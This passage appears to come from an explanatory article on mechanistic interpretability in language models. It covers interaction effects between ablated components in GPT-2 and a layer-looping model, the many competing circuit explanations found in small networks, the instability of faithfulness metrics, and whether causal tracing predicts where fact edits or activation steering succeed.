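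$$\delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear, and small if the prompts barely differ.

The paper tests this on 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Restoring one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, raised the preference for the right name by 2.58 logits, more than restoring any other head did. Removing it from the normal run lowered that preference by only 0.29, ranking it 12th. Restoring the heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect, but removing them lowered the preference.

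Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, it rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. But closer prompts aren't better in every way, since with swapped names all four induction heads in the published circuit would drop out of the top 26.

Measuring interactions between particular heads requires removing them together. Head 2 in layer 10, a documented backup, had an effect of 0.05 in the normal model and 0.31 after the name movers were removed. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect in both cases, so they don't act as backups in this sense.

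Interactions can be large enough to reverse the sign of a group's contribution. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the preference by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contributed +1.44 logits while the circuit was intact and −1.08 after it was ablated. If we treat the circuit and the remaining heads as two players, the Shapley value of the remaining heads is about +0.18, which averages the two contributions and is far from both.

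Other interactions are small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured the effect of replacing a name mover's output before and after changing one of the earlier heads that steer its attention. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size. However, they set the name mover's output by hand each time, so the test leaves out the main way the earlier head influences it, which is by changing where it attends. They call the result exploratory.

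They also show why patching one component at a time can miss an interaction altogether. Suppose that B's output normally follows A's according to $b = ma + c$, and that A's normal value is $a_0$. Patching A moves $b$ along this line, and patching B leaves $a$ at $a_0$. The product

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is therefore zero in every such run. A researcher could add any multiple of it to a description of the network, and the description would fit the data equally well. For descriptions that are polynomials of degree three or less, such invisible terms take up 30% of the dimensions with two components and 71% with five. Real connections are not exactly linear, so in trained models the term was faint instead of invisible. In 171 of 185 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when Kadu and colleagues patched both components together.

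Whole layers can interact even more strongly than heads. In *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model that can run layers 7 to 18 twice each. They removed what chosen layers added on their second pass and measured the rise in prediction loss in thousandths of a nat per token.

| Second passes removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint as share of sum |
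|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 7, 8, 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 | 33% |
| Layers 10, 11, 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 | 18% |
| Layers 13, 14, 15 | 8.00 | 1.23 | 15% |
| Layers 16, 17, 18 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Layers 7, 11, 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 | 101% |
| Layers 10, 14, 18 | 9.56 | 9.13 | 96% |

The shares for all four spaced triplets were between 96% and 103%. Adding up single effects works well for these triplets, but it overstates the damage by a factor of three to seven for adjacent layers.

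Backups would produce the opposite result, since removing a component and its backup together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The damage from removing only layer 10's second pass was 7.28, about twice that from removing it along with the next two. A plausible explanation is that each second pass relies on the one before, so skipping one does more harm than skipping several in a row. Training without the later repetitions may also contribute, but that would directly explain only the removal of layers 16 to 18, since removing any other adjacent triplet leaves a gap that never occurred in training. Distance between layers doesn't fully explain the result either, because the share was 47% for layers 10 and 11 but 97% for layers 9 and 10.

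### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triplets and about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets of all sizes. Testing every pair is feasible in a model of this size, but GPT-2 XL has about 719,000 pairs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* concludes that methods guaranteed to account for all interactions are intractable for current models.

Researchers therefore have to narrow the search. They can group heads by function, as Wang and colleagues did to find the backup name movers, or remove known components first and look for heads that gain influence, as conditional co-ablation does. Mueller recommends testing each component twice, by removing it when it is active and activating it when it is not. In the first table, these tests would find all four members of the gates.

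Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components to save computation, because single ablations would not miss components at random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these ablations would systematically miss those kinds.

### Many explanations, one behaviour

At least three circuits reproduce the output of an OR gate: A alone, B alone, and both together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

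They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. For each part, they listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that is consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 interpretations per part on average, and 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

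As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but none of the networks in the size comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. In a redundant network, both explanations could be true, just as either of two rocks could break a bottle. Explanations that assign different algorithms to the same neurons are harder to reconcile.

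Test results also depend on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a *faithfulness* of 87%, meaning that the circuit's preference for the right name was 87% as strong as the full model's. In the retests, the score could exceed 100% or fall below zero, depending on whether Miller and colleagues ablated heads or connections, which replacement they used and whether they treated token positions separately. The version of the test closest to the original hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%.

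The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the model's. If the model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5, the ratio of the averages is 70%, but the average of the ratios is 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average score can still have a preference much stronger or weaker than the model's on some prompts.

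Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, where the right circuit ought to be known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit, but it can be left out if the test instead substitutes its value from another prompt, because that value carries the same positions.

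### Fixing the question first

One reply is that explanations need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Two circuits can both meet that standard, though people may choose different parts to change depending on which circuit they use.

Those who do want a single explanation need stricter tests. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. Large models trained on varied data might have fewer competing explanations than toy networks, but they argue that this would need evidence.

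Miller and colleagues reply that much of the disagreement comes from not defining the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences suits those who only want to know how the model chooses between the names. Kadu and colleagues similarly advise listing the candidate explanations before the experiment and checking which ones it could distinguish.

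The same approach resolves the disagreement in the first table. An engineer who wants to delete one component safely needs the single-removal effect, and can delete A. Someone who wants to eliminate a behaviour needs the joint-removal effect, because B still produces the behaviour when only A is deleted. Shapley values are useful when scores must add up to the total, but they don't predict the result of any particular intervention. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* recommends reporting interactions as findings instead of trying to remove them, since their size shows when a single score can't be trusted.

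### Does attribution predict where to intervene?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing partly to choose which MLP layers to edit, on the assumption that the layer where a fact is located is a good place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine layers with Meng and colleagues' method, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at the same layer.

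At layer 6, the method's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%.

This is partly because the edits worked almost everywhere. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override information from others. Erasing or strengthening facts gave similar results. Tracing was most predictive when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings, which closely copies the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation.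 They conclude that tracing shows where a normal run carries information but doesn't show where best to change it.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a similar gap for steering, where success varied much more. They studied mathematics solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the logit lens showed the strongest push towards the written sign in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most, which flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs in new cases. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923.

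Phi-4 had the most consistently late decisions, at 97% and 100% on the two tasks, but steering flipped only about 4% of its errors on each. Its preference for the wrong sign was unusually strong, with a median margin of 17.8 logits on one task, and about 15 layers contributed to it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to steering partly to this redundancy.

Redundancy explains the results for Qwen-2.5-72B better than those for Phi-4. On one task, removing the sign direction from any single layer of Qwen did almost nothing, while removing it from five layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by 2.52 logits, as in an OR gate. In Phi-4, replacing the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits. If those layers were only backing each other up, removing them all should have had a larger effect. Other components may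 have compensated, or the averages may have preserved a constant push towards minus.

The intervention can flip a wrong sign without correcting the model's reasoning, because the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake". In Llama-3.3-70B, the same intervention broke 95% of the *correct* minus signs on one task and none of the 72 correct plus signs.

The depth at which a decision peaks is a coarse form of attribution. Decisions peaked deep in every model, so this measure could hardly have predicted such different results. More detailed attribution showed that contributions in Phi-4 were spread almost evenly over its late layers instead of concentrated in a few, which was a clue. After studying a first batch of cases, Agarwal and colleagues correctly predicted that Phi-4 would resist steering on the second batch.
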